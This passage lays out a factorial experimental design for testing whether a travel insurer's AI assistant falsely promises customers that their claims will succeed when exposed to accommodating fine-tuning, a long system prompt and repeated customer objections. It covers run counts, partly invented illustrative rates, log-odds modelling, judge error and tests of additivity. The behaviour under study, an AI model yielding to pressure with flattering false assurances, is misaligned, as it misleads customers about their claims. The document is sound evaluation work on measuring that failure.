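The travel insurer could test its assistant with a full factorial design. The three pressures are fine-tuning on accommodating staff, the forty-page system prompt and repeated objections from the customer. Their respective alternatives are the original model, a one-page prompt and neutral customer messages. The neutral messages should match the objections in number and length, so that the effect of a longer conversation isn't mistaken for that of user pressure. The insurer would record whether the assistant's final reply falsely promises that the claim will succeed.

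The insurer writes 100 difficult claims and tests each one in all eight conditions. It needs to repeat each test because a model's answer can vary by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) found that 18% to 28% of harmful requests, depending on the model, received different decisions across 20 samples.

It first runs the four conditions with no pressure or one pressure. It uses these results to calculate predicted rates for the combinations, and records the predictions before testing them. In the table, the first four rates are invented results and the others are predictions. For simplicity, all the claims are equally difficult.

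| Condition | Runs per claim | Total runs | Rate if log-odds add | Rate if percentages add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No added pressure** | 40 | 4,000 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| **Training** | 20 | 2,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| **Long prompt** | 20 | 2,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| **Objections** | 20 | 2,000 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| **Training and long prompt** | 10 | 1,000 | 11.9% | 7.7% |
| **Training and objections** | 10 | 1,000 | 18.2% | 10.5% |
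| **Long prompt and objections** | 10 | 1,000 | 18.2% | 10.5% |
| **All three** | 10 | 1,000 | 37.8% | 13.5% |

This makes 14,000 runs. The insurer should keep the model version fixed and repeat some of the first four conditions alongside the combinations, to check whether anything else has changed.

The main scale is log-odds, but the insurer should also report percentage points. Because averaging over easy and hard claims can create a false interaction, the additive formula gives each claim i its own baseline, bᵢ:

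log-odds = bᵢ + tT + pP + oO

T, P and O are 1 when training, the long prompt and objections, respectively, are present, and 0 otherwise. The insurer fits this formula to the individual runs, then adds terms for the interactions. To calculate the uncertainty, it resamples whole claims, since runs of the same claim are not independent. Claims that never produce a false promise don't help estimate the size of the effects, so the insurer should report how many there are.

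Human reviewers should check every reply that an automated judge marks as a false promise, which would be about 1,300 replies at these rates. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of acceptable replies as false promises, it would inflate the lowest rates most. The pressures would then appear to amplify each other by about 0.4 in log-odds, even if their effects added exactly. Reviewers should also check a sample of the replies marked as acceptable.

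The main result is the departure from additivity when all three pressures are present. If L is the log-odds in a condition, then:

D = L(all three) − L(training) − L(long prompt) − L(objections) + 2L(none)

With these numbers, D has a standard error of about 0.3, or more if the pressures affect some claims more than others. Before the test, the insurer decides that a 95% confidence interval for D that excludes zero will count against additivity. It also decides that a 90% interval entirely between −1 and +1 will mean the effects add closely enough for its purposes. That margin is wide, allowing a joint rate anywhere from 18% to 62%. Halving the margin would take about four times as many runs.

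D could be close to zero because one pair of pressures amplifies and another interferes, so that their effects cancel. The insurer therefore also tests each pair separately, allowing for the three extra comparisons. The strongest evidence against additivity would be a reversal that held up in fresh runs. For example, objections might raise the rate from 1.8% to 7.6% in the original model but lower it from 4.7% to 2% in the fine-tuned one. A reversal is strong evidence because no order-preserving change of scale can remove it.
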